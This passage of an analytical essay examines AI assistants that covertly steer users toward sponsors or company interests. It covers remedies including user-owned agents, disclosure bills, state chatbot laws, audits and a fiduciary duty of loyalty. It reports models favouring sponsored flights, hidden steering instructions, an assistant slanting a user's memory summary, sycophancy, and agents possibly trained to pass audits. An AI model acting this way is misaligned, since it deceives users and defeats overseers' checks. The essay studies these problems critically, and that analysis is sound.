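*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user-owned assistant could work. An agent on the user's phone reads her calendar, budget and past choices and turns her request into a plan. It asks online services for options, telling them only what they need to know, and they send back candidates with reasons the agent can check. The agent ranks the candidates itself and asks her before it does anything sensitive. Running everything on the phone wouldn't be enough, because a phone has no live prices and can't issue a plane ticket. In the phonograph case, this agent would pick the $300 offer if the service included it in the list, but the service could leave it out.

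Zhang and colleagues concede that whoever supplies the agent can shape its defaults and decide which services it finds. They want users to be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences and to switch suppliers without losing its memory. They also want the agent's decisions kept separate from the supplier's commercial aims. But they suggest that agents and platforms share revenue, since platforms would otherwise have little reason to cooperate. If some sellers pay the supplier more than others, the phonograph problem returns. Two of the researchers work for Huawei, a phone maker that would gain if assistants moved onto phones.

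An open-weight model on the tenant's own computer would still protect her in several ways. She would write the system prompt, so no operator could add a sponsor to it. No new owner could change the model overnight, and her history would stay on her computer. Even the obedience that made models favour sponsors in the flight test would benefit her, because she would be giving the instructions.

Running a model at home wouldn't protect her from the effects of the developer's training. DeepSeek's model refused to answer many questions about Chinese politics, even in English. Kapoor and colleagues note that people have found ways around the censorship in Chinese models, though these may not last. Refusals are also easy to notice. If the model's answers slightly favour self-interest whenever she asks about her mother or her brother, she won't know there is a bias to remove. Her assistant would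 also search the same web as everyone else's.

Portable memory would make it easier to leave an assistant, but a short summary like those in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues leaves out most of what an assistant learns about its user over several years. The old assistant may also be the one that writes the summary. If it records that a tenant "cares about fairness to small landlords" after spending a year nudging her toward that view, the next assistant will inherit the slant.

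### Labels that nobody sees

Existing law mostly relies on disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to disclose advertising clearly and conspicuously. Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to show that it is one, on whose behalf it appears and why this user is seeing it. Both rules depend on a person seeing the label, but an assistant may leave it out of its summary. If the assistant also makes the purchase, the user may see only a receipt. The phonograph case involves only a choice between two sellers, so there is no advertisement to label.

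Much of the required information about advertisements never reaches the assistant. Pouryousef and colleagues checked the advertisements that assistants' tools return and found that 30.0% named the advertiser, 28.7% stated the commercial relationship and 5.5% explained why the advertisement was selected. Their proposed labelling scheme would let the user's software show these details whatever the model wrote. But "Sponsored" labels did little to protect the book buyers who saw them, while shopping agents were less likely to pick items with that label. A rule requiring machine-readable labels might therefore do more good than one aimed only at people.

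### Laws and bills of 2026

The most ambitious American proposal on advertising is the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), which Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced in the House in August. It is not yet law. It would require any company that runs a chatbot or AI search tool with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial arrangement has influenced an answer, including how general advice ranks a brand or whether it leaves one out. The company would also have to disclose when a third party has provided or paid for the system prompt, sources or training data behind an answer.

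Users could ask whether any answer in a conversation involved such an arrangement, and the company could not let its chatbot deny one. The company would have to keep an up-to-date internal register of these deals, though the bill doesn't require the company to publish it. The FTC and the states could enforce the law, and an injured user could sue for her losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

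In *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), Magaziner's office cites a study in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. If this is the flight test by Wu and colleagues, the description is too strong, especially given the replication, but the bill doesn't depend on that claim.

The bill covers much more than advertising labels. If the landlords' association paid the property-listings site to use a system prompt against rent caps, the site would have to disclose it. But the site could write the same prompt for its own reasons without disclosing it, because the bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, access or something else of value. The bill probably also wouldn't cover the instruction that shielded Elon Musk from criticism in Grok's answers, or the agent that chose a seller for its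 stand on animal cruelty. It therefore restrains outside parties who buy influence much more than it restrains the company that owns the assistant.

The bill would also be hard to enforce when a tool adds its own commission. It requires disclosure whenever an answer contains an affiliate link, but most of the advertising links that Pouryousef and colleagues found hid their destination, so the company that runs the assistant may not know what it must disclose.

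The laws that states have passed deal mainly with companion chatbots and children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in twelve states, three of which were in effect by September. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Ten give minors extra protection, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and features that keep them talking. In September, California added limits on chatbot sessions in a package of child-protection laws (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

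These laws do little to protect an adult whose assistant is steering her. She already knows that it is an AI, and in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that didn't. All the laws except Hawaii's also exempt chatbots that serve business purposes, and this exemption may well cover many shopping assistants.

More laws may follow, as state legislators had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In an earlier version of the tracker, Gluck and Fryc (2026) listed a Utah law that restricts both advertising inside chatbot conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. Of all these measures, a model bill from the privacy group EPIC (2026) bears most directly on an assistant's memory. It would restrict companies'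 use of personal data so that chatbots have less information to manipulate people with. The experiments so far suggest that personal information adds little to persuasion, so the bill might have only a small effect on influence, but it would also limit what a buyer such as Octave could do with years of users' confidences.

### Audits, published prompts and bans on hidden steering

None of these laws will have much effect unless someone can detect violations. Published system prompts let outsiders track changes in Grok's politics, but they can't reveal a slant that comes from training or from a hidden setting like the one in the companion trial by Kirk and colleagues. Readers must also trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Most operators don't publish their prompts. A law requiring them to would expose the property site's instruction about rent caps, though businesses would probably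 object that their prompts are trade secrets.

An outside audit tests an assistant's answers directly, so it can detect bias whatever its cause. An auditor could offer a shopping agent identical phonographs at two prices, attach a commission to the more expensive one, and count how often the agent buys each. The auditor could then swap the sellers' names to rule out a preference for one of them. Political audits are harder because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. Auditors would also need test accounts with months of history, since an assistant may treat a new user differently from one who has used it for a year.

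Kapoor and colleagues see the Digital Services Act as a model for compulsory audits of large platforms, but they doubt that the United States will copy it. Desai and Riedl instead suggest legal protection for companies whose agents pass rigorous tests. That could get companies to cooperate sooner, but it would also tempt them to train their agents for the tests, so auditors would have to keep some questions secret.

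Lawmakers could also ban hidden steering outright. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Promoting an overpriced phonograph or adding two sentences about basic income wouldn't meet that threshold. Magaziner's bill would ban companies from presenting sponsored content as the AI's own reasoning, which again covers only paid influence.

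A broader ban could cover any instruction to steer users that a company hides from them. The hidden instruction in the experiment by Velez and colleagues would clearly violate such a ban outside a study with consenting participants. Steering through training is a harder case, because every model has some default and a company can say that its model's default reflects its best judgement. In the United States, a law against a company's own political slant would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, since newspapers are free to take sides.

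The table shows which layers of control the main remedies reach.

| Remedy | Training | System prompt | Stored memory | Web pages and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Magaziner's disclosure bill | Paid influence only | Paid influence only | Paid influence only | Paid influence only |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
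| Outside audit of answers | Yes | Yes | Only with long-running test accounts | Yes |
| Duty of loyalty on developers | Yes | In their own products | In their own products | In how the assistant handles them |

Audits and a duty of loyalty would work much better together. An audit can detect a problem at every layer, but it can't by itself make anyone fix it. The duty gives users a claim, but they also need a way to find out that they have one. The duty would also have to bind operators, or the property site could escape it by running someone else's model.

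### Loyalty and flattery

A perfectly loyal assistant might also agree with its user too readily. Suppose the tenant is sure that rent caps never reduce construction, and her assistant aims only to please her. It will find the studies that support her and leave out the rest. She is then no better informed than if a company or campaign had steered her. Users may prefer this kind of agreement, judging by the ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined.

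Fiduciary law has a partial answer, because a fiduciary must serve a person's interests, which can differ from her opinions. A lawyer who tells a client that a hopeless case is strong has failed her, even if she enjoyed hearing it. Care and candour would similarly require the assistant to tell the tenant about good evidence that caps reduce building, and to leave the vote to her. The duty of care in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* also includes a duty to investigate, which might oblige a developer to look for flattery in its models before users complain. Washington State's chatbot law also addresses sycophancy, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker.

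This worry applies more strongly to user-owned assistants. Zhang and colleagues want the agent to follow goals and constraints set by the user, who could tell it to exclude articles by landlords. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that letting people choose what to pay attention to could have some bad effects, but consider it a worthwhile shift of power away from platforms. If a developer has trained its model to correct false beliefs, a user who removes the developer's influence also loses that protection.

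Giving the assistant more freedom to override a user's wishes for her own good also carries a risk, because someone, usually the developer, has to decide what is good for her. That risk seems acceptable on questions of fact but much less so on questions of value, where a loyal assistant could give her the best case for the other side and let her weigh it.

She could also give her assistant a standing instruction to start with the strongest argument against her view whenever she asks about a ballot. The people who would gain most from this instruction are probably the least likely to give it. Making it a default that users can switch off would help more of them, but then the developer would again be choosing the default.
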